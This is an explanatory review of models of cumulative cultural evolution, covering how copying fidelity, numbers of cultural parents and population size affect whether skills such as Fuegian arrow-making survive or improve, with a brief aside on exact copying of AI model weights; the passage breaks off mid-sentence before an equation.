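# Copying fidelity and the accumulation of technology: models of cumulative culture and what exact copying changes

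## The ratchet of technology and what copying fidelity means

Cumulative culture is socially learned knowledge that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Most human technology is cumulative in this sense. Since the 1980s, researchers in biology, anthropology and psychology have written mathematical models of when such knowledge grows, when it stalls and when a population loses it. The basic unit of these models is the trait, one piece of culture such as a skill, tool or technique.

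In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Joseph Henrich (2004) compares the toolkit of the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, the archipelago at the southern tip of South America, with the far simpler one of Tasmania. He describes how the Fuegians made a bone-tipped arrow in 14 steps with seven tools, four of them used only for making arrows. They needed four kinds of wood, all of which they had to straighten, and six other materials. Few people could work out alone how to straighten gnarled wood, carve a barbed head from bone or attach the feathers, and a small fault makes an arrow perform much worse.

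Such a skill lasts only if people in every generation learn it. A young Fuegian had to find someone who could make the arrows, learn every step that mattered, and keep making them until someone younger had learned too. The more steps there are, the harder this is. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner has a 95 percent chance of getting each step right, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting all 14 right is then 0.95^14, or about 49 percent. At 99 percent per step, it is about 87 percent. Real learners can do better than this because they can shoot a bad arrow, see it veer off, and go back to ask.

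All of that only keeps the arrow as it is. For the arrow to improve, somebody has to change a step, by design or by accident, in a way that makes a better arrow, and other people have to learn the change. The improvement can then be lost, like any other part of the craft, each time an older maker teaches a younger one.

### The ratchet

Michael Tomasello, a comparative psychologist, introduced the usual metaphor for this process: a ratchet, a toothed wheel with a catch that lets it turn forward and stops it from slipping back. The forward turns are improvements, and the catch is faithful copying, which preserves what earlier people achieved so that later people can build on it. *Human cumulative culture* (Dean, Vale and colleagues, 2013) traces the metaphor to a text he published in 1994. By 1999 he was writing of "faithful social transmission that can work as a ratchet to prevent slippage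 backward", and he added that many animal species invent things readily but have difficulty preserving them through faithful copying.

This image led to a claim about what sets humans apart. People teach, talk and imitate closely, so they pass on what they know largely intact. Other animals rely mostly on cruder ways of learning, such as local enhancement, in which one animal's activity draws another to the same spot and the newcomer works out the rest for itself. According to the claim, animals that learn in these cruder ways lose improvements as fast as they make them.

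The claim is that accumulation requires faithful copying and that humans copy more faithfully than other animals do. A mathematical model can examine the first part, but the second requires measurement. *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012) took up the first part, which they wrote that nobody had formally evaluated before. On the second, they knew of no data that gave the fidelity of different kinds of social learning, or typical values for different species.

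Not everyone accepted the claim in the meantime. In *Do Animals Have Culture?* (2003), Laland and Hoppitt agreed that human culture is much more likely than animal culture to be cumulative, but saw no reason yet to assume that this depends critically on teaching, imitation or language. Kevin Laland later modeled the idea with Hannah Lewis. Claidière and Sperber objected more sharply in *Imitation explains the propagation, not the stability of animal culture* (2009). On their account, a behavior is cultural only if it both spreads through a group and stays stable from one generation to the next. Imitation may account for much of the spread, but they argue that it is not faithful enough to explain the stability. Their case concerns animals, but if it also holds for people, something other than close copying may help keep human technology from slipping back.

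Researchers also disagree somewhat about what should count as cumulative. A group of animals can get to know more foods every decade without any single piece of that knowledge becoming more refined. Dean and colleagues call this accumulation. They keep the term cumulative culture for traits that grow more complex or more efficient as people modify them over many rounds of transmission. Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, likewise argues that some kinds of accumulation would never lead to a culture like the human one. The difference matters when reading the models because traits can become more numerous without becoming more refined.

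### Three meanings of fidelity

Transmission fidelity is how reliably or accurately a learner acquires what another individual knows. In *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, the philosopher Mathieu Charbonneau (2019) found no agreed meaning in the literature and noted that some definitions merely replace "fidelity" with a near synonym such as "accuracy". He also observed that researchers apply the word variously to a single episode of copying, to a way of learning as it works for a particular trait, or to everything a species can do through social learning. The claim about human uniqueness needs the last and widest of these, and researchers dispute how it could be measured. The models use narrower quantities, which differ from one model to the next.

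**The chance of acquiring a trait at all.** *One cultural parent makes no culture* (Enquist, Strimling and colleagues, 2010) treats a trait, such as being able to drive a car or cook yams, as either present or absent in a person. It does not consider how well the person does it. A learner tries to acquire the trait from a cultural parent, who may or may not be a biological parent. Fidelity, written *p*, is the probability that one attempt succeeds when the cultural parent has the trait. If the cultural parent has it with probability *q*, the attempt succeeds with probability *pq*. For example, if *p* is 0.9 and half of the possible cultural parents can make arrows, a learner who tries once has a 45 percent chance of learning to make them.

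Henrich instead gives each person a skill level, *z*, which might stand for how straight that person's arrow shafts are. Everybody tries to copy the most skilled person in the population. Each learner's resulting skill is a random draw from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side. The curve peaks a distance α below the expert's skill, so α measures how far the typical learner falls short. A second number, β, measures how widely skill varies among people who copy the same expert. If the expert has a skill of 10, α is 2 and β is 1, the most common outcome is 8, about four learners in five end up between 7 and 10, and roughly 13 percent surpass the expert.

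Both α and β depend on the skill as well as the learner. If a skill is hard to copy but everyone makes the same mistake, α is large and β is small. If people usually copy it correctly but occasionally make large errors, α is small and β is large. A single measure of "fidelity" would not distinguish these cases.

Lewis and Laland model the list of traits held by a whole population, without representing individual learners. The list changes one event at a time, when the population either gains or loses a trait. In the main version of their simulation, the loss rate is the probability that the next event is a loss, so a rate of 0.4 means that, on average, four in ten events are losses. It does not mean that 40 percent of all traits vanish in each generation, and it has no fixed relation to years.

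Lewis and Laland use the loss rate as a proxy for fidelity because a trait survives longer when people copy it well. This is reasonable, but the loss rate also depends on other things, such as population size. A small group can lose a skill it copies carefully if a few people die early, and a large population may keep a skill for a long time even if it copies carelessly. People also drop traits they no longer want, which the simulation allows for by making less useful traits more likely to disappear.

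The three measures can disagree. In a hypothetical settlement, every child learns to make arrows, but each child's arrows are slightly worse than the teacher's. Copying there is perfect by Enquist and colleagues' measure, because *p* equals 1, but poor by Henrich's, because α is above zero. Arrow-making stays on the population's list of traits until the arrows become so bad that people give up on them. In a neighboring settlement, only one child in three learns the craft, but those who do match their teachers exactly. Anyone who says that high fidelity produces cumulative culture has to say which of these settlements has high fidelity.

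### Where new traits come from

Copying, however good, adds nothing to what a population knows. Lewis and Laland distinguish three ways in which a new trait can arise.

- **Novel invention** creates a trait that builds on no existing trait. Somebody in a group that has never used stones as tools picks one up and cracks a nut with it.
- **Modification** makes a new variant of one existing trait. A baker who already knows a dough lets it rise overnight instead of for two hours. The old recipe can stay in use beside the new one.
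- **Combination** makes a new trait out of two existing ones, as when someone fixes an eraser to the end of a pencil.

The things people call inventions are rarely novel in this sense. Dean and colleagues, drawing on the historian George Basalla, give the example of Eli Whitney's cotton gin, patented in 1794, which separated short-staple cotton from its pods. It built on a long line of Indian machines, the charkhi, that separated long-staple cotton, and on the farm and milling machinery of the time. Guglielmo Marconi's radio similarly built on the physics of Hertz and Righi.

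Lewis and Laland use this distinction to measure complexity. They call traits that can arise by novel invention seed traits, and define a trait's complexity as the number of seed traits in it plus the number of modifications. If the pencil and the eraser each count as a seed trait, a pencil with an eraser has a complexity of 2. A better metal band to hold the eraser in place raises it to 3.

### Work that people can share and work that has to wait

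The number of steps does not determine how long they must take, because people can do some of them at the same time. In the arrow example, with invented times, straightening a shaft might take three hours, carving a head four, preparing the feathers one, and assembling the parts one more. A single maker would need nine hours. Three makers who divide up the parts would need five, because the head takes four hours and assembly takes one. A hundred makers would also need five hours for the first arrow, although they could have many more ready by then. Making the parts is parallel work, which many people can share, but assembly is serial because nobody can begin it until the parts are ready.

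Serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another because each needs the result of the one before. Making the arrow in this simplified form takes four tasks, but its serial depth is 2 because the parts must be made before they can be joined.

Improvements to a technology also have a serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. If people modify each of two seed traits four times in succession and then combine the results, the finished trait has a complexity of 10 by Lewis and Laland's count, from two seed traits and eight modifications. Its serial depth is only 6 (one invention, four modifications and one combination), because two groups can work on the two lines at the same time. If all eight modifications had belonged to a single line, each depending on the last, a second group could not have shortened the sequence.

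How long a sequence of changes takes depends on the cycle time, which is the time for one round of learning, trying something new, testing it and passing it on. An arrow-maker who wants to know whether a different barb holds better in a seal has to carve it, fit it and wait for a hunt. If results come only once a season, and each change to the barb depends on how the last one worked, ten changes take ten seasons. More makers could test ten unrelated ideas in one season, or try several barbs at once and perhaps find a good one sooner, but any change that depends on a hunt's result would still have to wait for that hunt.

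In every cycle, a learner must spend time or effort to reach what is already known, which is called the acquisition cost. A craft of 14 difficult steps may take years to learn. The time spent is separate from fidelity, since a slow apprenticeship can produce an excellent copy and a quick look can produce a bad one.

### When the copy is exact

All three models leave out perfect copying. Enquist and colleagues call perfect social learning unrealistic and assume that *p* is below 1. In Henrich's model, perfect replication would require both α and β to be zero, and he points out that the probability of an exact copy is zero under his assumptions. Lewis and Laland never set the loss rate to zero in their main simulations. These choices are reasonable for people who learn crafts by watching one another.

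Exact copying, meaning duplication without error, is routine for digital data, so models of cumulative culture that assume imperfect copying do not describe it. Such data includes the weights of a trained AI model, which are the numbers that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds. The weights can be copied by transferring a file, without repeating the training, and the copy has the same abilities and faults as the original.

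With exact copying, the catch on Tomasello's ratchet would hold every time, at least for as long as someone keeps the file. Accumulation would still require somebody or something to produce new traits, find out which of them are better, and wait for whatever results the next step needs. The question is what limits accumulation once poor copying no longer does.

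## How faithfully a skill must be copied to survive

Unless copying is perfect, some people who try to learn a skill fail, so the skill loses practitioners with each generation and survives only if something offsets the loss. Enquist and colleagues calculated how fast the loss proceeds and what could offset it. Their model leaves out improvement and gives only the share of people who have a trait many generations later. That share matters for the ratchet because nobody can improve a technique that has disappeared.

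### One cultural parent

Suppose that 80 of every 100 adults can make arrows. Each child picks one adult at random and tries once to learn, and the attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.9 if the adult has the skill. The child's chance of learning is 0.8 × 0.9, so 72 in 100 can make arrows in the next generation and about 65 in the one after. If the share starts at x₀, the share after *t* generations is

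x₀ × p^t

In the model, children can learn the skill only if their cultural parent has it, and they then succeed with probability *p*. At *p* = 0.9, the share of people with the skill falls to about a tenth of its starting value in 22 generations. A higher *p* slows the fall, but the skill eventually disappears at any value below 1 because nothing in the model replaces the losses from failed learning.

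Repeated attempts at learning slow the loss of a skill but don't stop it. A child who makes *n* attempts with the same adult learns with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, provided that the adult has the skill. Two attempts at 0.9 each give 0.99, which stretches the fall to a tenth from 22 generations to 229. The fall continues because no number of attempts helps a child whose cultural parent cannot make arrows. Enquist and colleagues point out that this is a problem for experimenters too. In many studies of social learning, one demonstrator teaches one observer, and a long chain of such pairs will eventually lose whatever skill the researchers started with.

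### Several cultural parents

Now let each attempt be with a different adult, again picked at random. If a share *x* of adults have the trait, one attempt succeeds with probability px and fails with probability 1 − px. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − px)^n, and everyone else learns the trait. The share in the next generation, x′, is therefore

x′ = 1 − (1 − px)^n

When the trait is rare, hardly any learner meets two people who have it, so the right-hand side is close to *pnx*. A trait known to one person in a thousand will be known to about *pn* people in a thousand a generation later. It spreads if *pn* is greater than 1 and dwindles otherwise. As the trait becomes common, more attempts are redundant because the learner has already succeeded with somebody else, so growth slows and the share of people with the trait settles where *x′* equals *x*.

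The condition *pn* > 1 is exact because the curve for x′, plotted against *x*, starts at zero and bends downward throughout. It can meet the line x′ = x at only one point above zero, and only if it starts out steeper than that line, which requires *pn* > 1. The population then moves toward that point from any starting share above zero.

With two cultural parents, a trait persists only if *p* exceeds 0.5. The share of people who have it then settles at x = (2p − 1)/p², which at *p* = 0.6 is 0.2/0.36, or about 56 percent. If everybody has the trait at the start, the share drops to 84 percent after one generation and 75 percent after two, and keeps falling toward 56. If only a tenth of people have it at the start, the share climbs toward the same level.

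A trait can survive without being common. When *p* = 0.51 and each person has two cultural parents, the trait persists in only about 8 percent of people. The table gives both thresholds, calculated from the equation above, for several numbers of cultural parents.

| Cultural parents | *p* must exceed this for the trait to survive | *p* at which 90 percent of people have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no value below 1 is enough | no value below 1 is enough |
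| 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

With ten cultural parents, nine people in ten can end up with the skill even if more than three-quarters of attempts to learn it from someone who has it fail. If each step is copied correctly 95 percent of the time, *p* for the 14-step arrow is about 0.49. With two cultural parents, *pn* is then about 0.98 and the craft slowly disappears. With three, about 74 percent of people would keep it.

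The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which may not be true in practice. A child with poor eyesight who fails to learn from one arrow-maker will probably fail with the next, so having ten teachers helps that child much less than the formula implies.

Learners with more cultural parents also make more attempts, but the two effects can be separated by fixing the total at ten attempts, each with *p* = 0.2. If a learner makes all ten with one person, the chance of success is 89 percent when that person has the trait, and the trait still dies out. With five attempts each with two people, the trait settles at about 76 percent of the population. With one attempt each with ten people, it settles at about 84 percent, so most of the benefit comes from adding the second person.

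Enquist and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of 100 people over 300 generations. There were six equally learnable ways of doing the same task, and people had a small chance of inventing one alone. The largest gain came from adding a second cultural parent. People with several cultural parents were also more likely to share one way of doing the task. With a single cultural parent, all six ways tended to remain about equally common, even at high rates of invention.

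### Can anything rescue a skill with one teacher?

A useful trait might survive because it keeps people alive. In Enquist and colleagues' model, people with the trait live *s* times as long as those without it, so they have *s* times as long to pass it on. The trait persists if *sp* is greater than 1. At *p* = 0.9, it must lengthen survival time by more than 11 percent to persist, and by 111 percent to keep 90 percent of people skilled. At *p* = 0.5, it must more than double survival time to persist.

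They call differences of this size extremely unlikely, citing measurements of natural selection in wild populations. A few human skills, such as making warm clothes in the Arctic, might be exceptions. But even there, people who cannot sew may wear clothes that others have made, which reduces the survival advantage of knowing how.

A skill may also survive if people who fail to learn it from others work it out alone. If they do so with probability *a*, the share of people with the skill settles at a/(1 − p(1 − a)). To keep that share at 90 percent when *p* = 0.9, *a* has to be 47.4 percent, which means nearly half the population would have the skill even without copying. If only one person in a hundred could work the skill out alone, copying from a single cultural parent at the same *p* would raise the share from 1 percent to about 9 percent, so the skill would still be rare.

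This may be how some animal traditions persist. Black rats, for example, learn from their mothers to strip pine cones but also need plenty of practice on their own. This mechanism does little to explain cumulative culture, where *a* is close to zero by definition, and so is the share of people who would keep the skill.

### Choosing whom to copy

Both of these ways to keep a skill alive assume that learners take whichever cultural parent they happen to get. But a young person who wants to make arrows can look for an arrow-maker. If every learner could find one without any time or effort, the share of skilled people would settle within one generation at 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt to learn succeeds and *n* is the number of attempts per person. The skill would then survive even if each person tried only once and copying was poor. At *p* = 0.2, a fifth of each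 generation would learn it, and the next generation would seek those people out.

Enquist and colleagues treat this case as an upper limit, because searching takes time that could have gone into further attempts. They suspect that animals rarely choose in this way but that humans may do so more often. This seriously limits how well their result applies to human crafts, since anyone who has seen a good arrow can ask who made it. They reply that choosing a teacher means considering several people first, which in many respects resembles having several cultural parents.

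When learners cannot tell who has the trait, they may choose whom to copy by success. Suppose having the trait doubles a person's chance of being successful. A learner can make every attempt with one successful person, or make each attempt with a different person picked at random. At *p* = 0.2 and with six attempts, the equations give 48 percent of people skilled if learners copy one successful person and 37 percent if they copy random people. Copying random people does better with eight attempts, at 70 percent against 66, and with ten, at 84 against 79. These figures ignore the time it would take to find a successful person.

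Spreading the attempts across several people usually works better because a successful person may still lack the trait, and then every attempt to learn it from that person fails. With ten attempts at *p* = 0.5, a learner should rely on the successful person alone only if having the trait makes success more than 512 times as likely.

A rare trait has an even harder time spreading if learners refuse to learn from anyone unsuccessful. If only a fifth of people are successful and learners pass over everyone else they meet, the trait needs at least 13 encounters per learner to spread at *p* = 0.2, whereas six are enough if learners try with everyone. These results concern whether people acquire a trait at all, which is a different problem from that of Henrich's learners, who copy the best practitioner in order to do it better.

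### Small groups and bad luck

A trait with *pn* above 1 lasts forever in an infinitely large population, but in a real one it eventually disappears when, by chance, nobody is left who has it. Enquist and colleagues worked out how long that takes in populations of 30, 50 and 100 people with two cultural parents each. Around the threshold of *p* = 0.5, a small increase in *p* turns short-lived traits into ones they call "virtually immortal", and the change is sharper in larger populations.

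This is because chance matters less in a larger group. At *p* = 0.6, about 17 people in a group of 30 have the trait on average, and a rough calculation from the equation for x′ suggests that this number typically varies by four or five. In a group of 100, about 56 people have it, and the number varies by about eight, so chance is much less likely to eliminate the trait. When *pn* is below 1, a larger group helps much less, because the trait declines each generation even without bad luck.

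New traits are at much greater risk because only one person has them. In a population of 100 with two cultural parents and *p* = 0.6, the inventor passes the trait to 1.2 people on average, which is enough for growth. But there is still a 30 percent chance that nobody in the next generation learns it, and a chance of about 70 percent that it never takes hold. These odds do not depend on how useful the trait is. Biologists had puzzled over why good ways of getting food that animals invented so seldom spread, and on this account chance alone can explain many of the failures.

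Enquist and colleagues believe that the threshold fills a gap in Tomasello's argument, since it had not been obvious why better copying should lead to improvement. If a slightly higher *p* makes a trait last far longer, people have far longer to improve it. The argument is plausible, but the model does not include improvement, so it cannot test whether the extra time leads to it.

### How many traits a population can hold

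The calculations so far have followed one trait at a time. Strimling, Sjöstrand and colleagues (2009), in *Accumulation of independent cultural traits*, asked how much culture a population of a given size can carry. Their model, as Kempe, Lycett and Mesoudi describe it in *From cultural traditions to cumulative culture*, repeats three steps. First, one of the *N* people in the population dies, and a newcomer with no traits replaces them. The newcomer then picks one other person at random and learns each of that person's traits with probability *p*. Finally, the newcomer invents an average of μ traits that nobody else in the population has.

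Each newcomer has only one cultural parent, so every trait eventually disappears. The number of different traits in the population still stays stable because newcomers keep inventing others. Kempe and colleagues report that this number rises with population size, copying accuracy and inventiveness.

In a model where newcomers on average learn a share *p* of what another person knows and invent μ new traits, the average number of traits per person settles at μ/(1 − *p*). If every second newcomer invents one trait (μ = 0.5), raising *p* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises this average from 5 traits to 50. Population size does not affect the average.

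In a large population, the total number of different traits is about μN × ln(1/(1 − *p*))/*p*, where ln is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 people with μ = 0.5, that is roughly 1,300 traits at *p* = 0.9 and 2,300 at *p* = 0.99. Cutting copying failures to a tenth therefore multiplies what each person knows by ten but less than doubles what the population knows. Doubling the population doubles the total and leaves each person knowing as much as before. Most of these traits could easily be lost, since at *p* = 0.9 only about four people know the average trait.

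In Kempe and colleagues' model, a new trait spreads beyond its inventor with probability p/(1 + p), which is always less than one half, however accurate the copying. They compare this with chimpanzees at Mahale in Tanzania, where about 43 percent of the innovations recorded over 30 years did not spread. They consider the agreement reasonable, although in the model at least half fail to spread. Young chimpanzees may well have more than one chance to learn, which could explain the difference.

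*On the number of independent cultural traits carried by individuals and populations* (2011) extends this work from averages to the whole distribution. As traits become more numerous, the number a person knows approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events. If people know 25 traits on average, for example, about two-thirds know between 20 and 30. The averages depend on details such as how a population divides into groups and whether people prefer common traits.

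The traits in these models are independent, meaning that none builds on another, so they become more numerous but not more refined. Kempe and colleagues also model a single skill with successive levels, which a learner must reach in order. The condition *pn* > 1 still applies to the first level, but higher levels are harder to keep because the chance of learning level *l* from one knowledgeable person is p^l. At *p* = 0.9, that chance is 59 percent for the fifth level and 35 percent for the tenth.

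### How close copying comes to perfect

The rule that one cultural parent is never enough depends on *p* being below 1, and in practice how far below matters a great deal. Enquist and colleagues judged in 2010 that people rarely copy with a fidelity as high as 0.9 and that other animals do so even more rarely. They wrote that birdsong is among the most faithful systems known in animals, yet it has an error rate of 15 to 25 percent per generation, even though young birds listen to several tutors.

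Later evidence suggests that this was too pessimistic, at least for one species. Lachlan, Ratmann and Nowicki (2018), in *Cultural conformity generates extremely stable traditions in bird song*, recorded the repertoires of 615 male swamp sparrows from six populations in the United States. They simulated song learning under many assumptions and kept the simulations that best matched the recordings. They estimated an error rate of 1.85 percent per syllable, with a plausible range of roughly 0.6 to 4.7 percent. The true rate is probably lower, because some apparent errors may be syllables that immigrant birds brought with them.

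An error here means that a bird sings a different syllable from the one it set out to learn, which is not quite the same as failing to acquire a trait. If the two were the same, *p* would be about 0.98, and a syllable that each bird learned from a single tutor would still shrink to a tenth of its starting share in about 120 generations. Yet in the fitted simulations, 8.6 percent of syllable types were more than 500 years old.

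Lachlan and colleagues attribute this stability to both accurate copying and conformity. Their young sparrows sample about five adults and favor syllables that several of them sing. If a third of the syllables a bird hears are of one type and the rest are all different, the bird picks the common type first with a probability of 45 percent instead of 33. This preference only works if a learner has heard several singers, so the sparrow results support the case for multiple cultural parents. They also weaken the claim that faithful copying is rare.

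The simulated ages assume that conditions stay stable for thousands of years, which is unlikely in any marsh. Recordings provide some direct evidence over a period of decades. Seventeen of the 19 syllable types that at least two males sang in New York's Hudson Valley in 2009 also appear in recordings from the 1970s.

Human crafts present a different difficulty, because ethnographers report that many pass from one parent to one child. Fathers teach sons to make arrowheads or work glass, and mothers teach daughters to weave or make pots. Enquist and colleagues reply that in most of these cases nobody has measured who learned from whom, and that other teachers may help. Among the Maya, 64 percent of sons learned to hunt from their fathers, but 13 percent learned from other relatives and 23 percent from people outside the family.

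They also acknowledge that long apprenticeships, such as a sushi chef's, may bring human copying close to perfect in some cases. They add that an imperfectly copied craft may still last as long as people need it, until something better replaces it.

Enquist and colleagues leave forgetting out of their model, but they acknowledge that it would make a trait with one cultural parent even harder to keep. Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) emphasize in *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique* that people can abandon what they have learned and learn it again later, so a trait's success depends partly on how well people retain it. Even moderate forgetting can matter near the threshold. With two cultural parents and *p* = 0.6, *pn* is 1.2. If a fifth of those who learn the trait forget it before they can pass it on, the effective value drops to 0.96 and the trait dies out.

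The exception for apprenticeships matters a great deal for crafts that people practice all their lives. At *p* = 0.99, a craft learned from a single cultural parent takes 69 generations to lose half its practitioners, or about 1,700 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Few tools stay in use that long. The model still predicts eventual loss at any *p* below 1, even 0.999.

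## How many learners it takes to improve a skill

Enquist and colleagues' model tracks how many people have a trait, so it leaves out crafts that people keep practicing but with less skill each generation. Henrich asked whether a population's average skill rises or falls from one generation to the next. In his model, this depends on how many people learn from one another, because a larger group is more likely to include a learner who surpasses the teacher.

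### Henrich's equation

Each of *N* learners copies the expert, the most skilled person in the older generation, and typically falls short by α, with a scatter of β. Average skill rises if the expert's lead over the average adult is larger than the average learner's shortfall.

The adults learned in the same way, so their skills also follow a Gumbel distribution with spread β. The best of *N* adults is on average β ln *N* above the mean. If β is 1, the best of 100 adults is on average about 4.6 above the mean, and the best of 1,000 is about 6.9 above it.

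The average learner does slightly better than the most common result, because the distribution has a long upper tail. The difference is 0.577β, where 0.577 is a mathematical constant named after Euler, so the average shortfall is α − 0.577β. Subtracting this from the expert's lead gives the change in mean skill per generation:

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Mean skill stays constant when the pool of learners equals the critical population size, *N\**:

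N\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)

For the expert in the earlier example, with an α of 2 and a β of 1, *N\** is about 4, so five learners are enough for the skill to improve. For a harder skill, with α/β = 8, the threshold is about 1,670 learners. Such a skill improves by 0.87β per generation in a pool of 4,000 learners but declines by 0.52β in a pool of 1,000. A skill with α/β = 5 improves in both pools.

| α/β | Critical population size | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
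|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.87β | +2.48β |
| 7 | 616 | +1.87β | +0.48β |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.52β |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13β | −1.52β |

Henrich illustrates the effect with ratios of 7 and 9, and writes that the harder skill still improves slowly with 4,000 learners, but his equation gives a slight loss. This error does not affect his argument, because any skill with a ratio between about 7.5 and 8.9 improves in the larger pool and deteriorates in the smaller one. He built the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost complex tools, but not simple ones, after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

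Because the model uses the logarithm of *N*, doubling the pool always adds 0.69β per generation, whether it grows from 50 to 100 learners or from 5,000 to 10,000. Each one-unit increase in α/β multiplies the number of learners needed by 2.7.

Improvement depends on the rare learner who surpasses the expert, about one in 3,000 at α/β = 8. At least one learner does so in about 74 percent of generations when the pool is 4,000, but in only 29 percent when it is 1,000. In the other generations, the best learner is less skilled than the expert was, and the next generation copies from that lower level.

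For the same reason, a single brilliant arrow-maker cannot save the craft in the smaller pool. That person raises the standard for everyone, but each later generation loses 0.52β on average until the advance is gone. Henrich uses this to distinguish his account from one in which small groups lose traits by bad luck. If a group lost a useful tool by chance, someone could reinvent it and it could spread again. In his model, a reinvented hard skill deteriorates again as long as the pool stays too small.

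### Two effects of copying error

Copying errors reduce skill on average (α), but their variation (β) also produces the improvements. Henrich points out that cultural evolution goes faster when people draw more varied conclusions from watching the same person.

For a skill with an α of 8 and a β of 1, halving α lowers the critical population size from 1,670 to 31, while halving β raises it to about 5 million. Halving both leaves it at 1,670, but the skill then changes only half as fast. More faithful copying can therefore make improvement easier, harder or neither, depending on which error shrinks. If copies had no scatter (a β of zero) and α were above zero, no population would be large enough to improve the skill.

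This complicates Tomasello's image of a ratchet, in which faithful copying only preserves improvements. Part of the complication comes from Henrich's model, whose β combines lucky mistakes, guesses and deliberate experiments, even though these need not change together. A teacher who corrects pupils' errors and then lets them try their own designs could reduce α while leaving β high.

Henrich measures a skill's complexity by the ratio α/β. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that two skills can have the same ratio even though one is much easier to copy. In his example, the average learner falls 3.8 short of the expert in one skill and only 0.042 short in the other. He prefers to measure complexity by this average shortfall. The ratio still determines the threshold, but it is a poor guide to how hard a skill feels to learn.

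### Who belongs to the pool

The *N* in the equation is the effective population size, the number of people who can learn the skill from one another. To estimate it for Tasmania, Henrich started with 4,000 inhabitants. He excluded children, and also one sex because men and women did different work, which left 1,000. Excluding older people, who seldom take up new practices, reduced the number to 800. By his equation, 4,000 learners can sustain skills with ratios up to 8.9, and 800 can sustain skills with ratios up to 7.3.

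The pool can also be larger than a community if the community's members often meet people from elsewhere. But 4,000 people split into four groups of 1,000 that never meet form four pools, and with a ratio of 8, each would slowly lose the skill.

In the equation, *N* is both the number of people who try to learn, each of whom might make a lucky improvement, and the number of people among whom every learner can find the best teacher. The two numbers differ in a population of thousands whose members each know a few dozen adults. Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, separated them by dividing the population into groups and letting people move from one group to another.

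In the simulation, each child first learned from a parent. The child could then try to learn from a more skilled adult in the same group, and was more likely to choose one who was much better. The child kept the result only if it was an improvement. Some people then moved to another group, more often where groups were closer together. Everyone started with a skill of 10, and each run lasted 100 generations.

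Adding groups raised mean skill until there were about 50 groups. After that, adding more made little difference, and mean skill depended instead on how much contact the groups had. In another simulation, groups were ten times as dense in one half of the world as in the other. The dense half remained more skilled throughout, even though people could cross the boundary. When density was equal everywhere but people in one half moved ten times as far, that half was also more skilled.

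Migrants bring skill levels that their new group lacks, which gives learners more variation to choose from. Powell and colleagues compared the smallest group that could improve a skill with and without migration. Migration reduced the number of adults each group needed, most of all for hard skills. They used this result to explain why art, ornaments and complex tools became common at different times in different regions. They argued that dense or well-connected populations could keep such skills without any change in mental abilities.

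Total population size matters less in later models. *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2016) reviews a model by Kobayashi and Aoki in which generations overlap, as they do in real populations. In this model, a skill can improve with far fewer people than in Henrich's. When learners can copy only their acquaintances, the number of connections and the rate of innovation matter more than total population size.

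Baldini's 2013 model, which they also review, gives similar results, except that total population size has a strong effect if innovations are rare and people pass skills on easily. The supply of improvements then limits the population's progress, and more people produce more improvements.

### How much depends on finding the best teacher

In 2011, Bentley and O'Brien suggested that the effect of population size might result from two assumptions in these models: that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, and that learners strongly prefer the most skilled teachers. They offered no formal proof, so Vaesen changed each assumption in turn to see whether the effect remained.

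Henrich chose the Gumbel distribution partly because it approximates what results when people repeatedly pick the highest value from many other distributions. He also tried a logistic distribution, which has a similar upper tail, and got much the same thresholds. Andersson and Read accept his reason for picking the best teacher, but say nothing justifies using the same distribution for the results of copying.

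Vaesen found that population size still matters in Henrich's model if skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), but less than with a Gumbel distribution. If the two distributions have the same standard deviation, shrinking the pool from 4,000 learners to 1,000 reduces the largest average shortfall that the population can make up by 17 percent with the Gumbel distribution and by 10 percent with the normal one.

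The thresholds themselves change far more. A skill that 4,000 learners could just maintain with the Gumbel distribution would need more than ten billion with the normal one, because people far above the average are much rarer. Vaesen calls it an open empirical question which distribution describes a craft such as arrow-making. Until someone measures it, a critical population size of 1,670 illustrates how the model works but is little help in estimating how many people a real craft needs.

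A bigger problem is the assumption that everyone copies the best person. Learners would have to find that person among hundreds or thousands, and that person would have to train an entire generation. Henrich agrees that this is unrealistic but considers it a cautious assumption for explaining losses, because a skill that declines even when everyone finds the best teacher would decline faster if some learners did not.

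Vaesen accepts that reply for losses but not for gains, which Powell and colleagues set out to explain. Their assumption that learners prefer skilled teachers favors the result they want to establish. He reran a single-group version of their model with other ways of choosing a teacher. When learners who had already learned from a parent picked a second adult at random, population size had almost no effect except in very small groups. In that version, each learner has at most two teachers, regardless of group size.

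When learners instead preferred adults of typical skill, the effect disappeared. These conformist learners pass over the rare person who has improved on the craft, so having more improvers helps little. Even with Powell and colleagues' rule, populations of 250 and 1,000 could sustain skills of about the same difficulty.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, extend the criticism to losses. They report that population size is unrelated to skill when learners conform or copy only their parents, and that it is related under random copying only over a limited range of sizes. This weakens Henrich's defense, because assuming that learners choose perfectly whom to copy is cautious when predicting whether a skill will decline, but not when judging whether a smaller population caused the decline. With conformist learners,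 the skill could decline in a population of any size.

It therefore matters how people in small societies choose their teachers. Vaesen and colleagues cite ethnographic studies in which children learn mostly from their parents, and other studies in which people later refine their skills in several ways, including copying successful people and copying what is common. Henrich had noted in 2004 that some estimates put parents' share of craft learning at 70 to 80 percent, while other studies put their influence on adult behavior at about 5 percent. He doubted the methods behind the high figures.

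He also showed how to include parents in the equation. If people copy the best practitioner a share *b* of the time and their parents otherwise, the change per generation becomes

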